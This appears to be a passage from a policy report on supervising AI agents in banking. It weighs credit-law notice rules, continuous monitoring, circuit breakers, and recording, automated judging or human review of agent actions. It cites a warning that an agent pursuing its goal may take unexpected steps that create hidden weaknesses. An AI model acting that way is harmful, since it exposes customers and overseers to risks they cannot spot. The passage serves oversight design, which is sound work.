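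### The case for relying on existing supervision

Some experts think banking supervisors need no new kind of duty. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. He has first-hand experience of supervision as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (American Banker, *Patrick T. Harker*).

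US credit law already requires evidence about each refused application, and it makes no exception for AI agents even though it doesn't mention AI. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. It must generally keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months. A provision of the EU AI Act outside Article 14 similarly lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Both rules apply after the decision, however, so an applicant who is wrongly refused still goes without the loan in the meantime, even if the explanation is accurate.

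Supervisors could also use their existing powers more continuously. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes periodic examinations as laborious and rigid, and proposes automated monitoring for routine items, continuous monitoring for medium risks, and full examinations only for the most serious risks. Supervisors would then notice problems sooner, but they would still be looking at reports about many cases, so they would probably miss a single stale refund.

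Banks themselves doubt that oversight can keep relying so heavily on validation. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that participants at Bank of England roundtables in February criticised traditional validation of agents, saying it "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply. Firms there wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* suggests that supervisors give more weight to continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and real-time circuit breakers. Banks would benefit from doing less work before release, but a circuit breaker, which halts activity when something passes a set limit, is similar to the firm-wide threshold that Knight lacked.

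Supporters of checking every action cite failures that no general review would predict. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may take an unexpected step and create a weakness that is hard to spot in real time. Further actions can then make the problem worse. This is a good reason to limit an agent's permissions and keep detailed records, but a weaker argument for a pre-action check, which would have to recognise the same weakness before the step took effect.

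Much of the disagreement comes from treating three demands as one. A regulator could require a bank to record every action, to have a program judge every action, or to have a person review every action. Recording takes little time; Nian and colleagues' tool added only milliseconds to each call. Automated judging also takes little computing time, but someone has to write good rules and deal with false alarms. Human review is impractical for large numbers of actions. Wehrung's objection to "computational pre-clearance" is strongest against this third demand, while Sirkkavaara wants recording and automated judging, with people reviewing only the riskiest cases.

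An examiner could use existing powers to test Harker's position by asking the bank for twenty refunds in which the facts changed between approval and payment, and for the record of what happened to each. A bank that stores the facts behind every approval could answer within an hour, while one that stores only the amount and the date might be unable to find a single case. But neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to keep the records it would need to answer.
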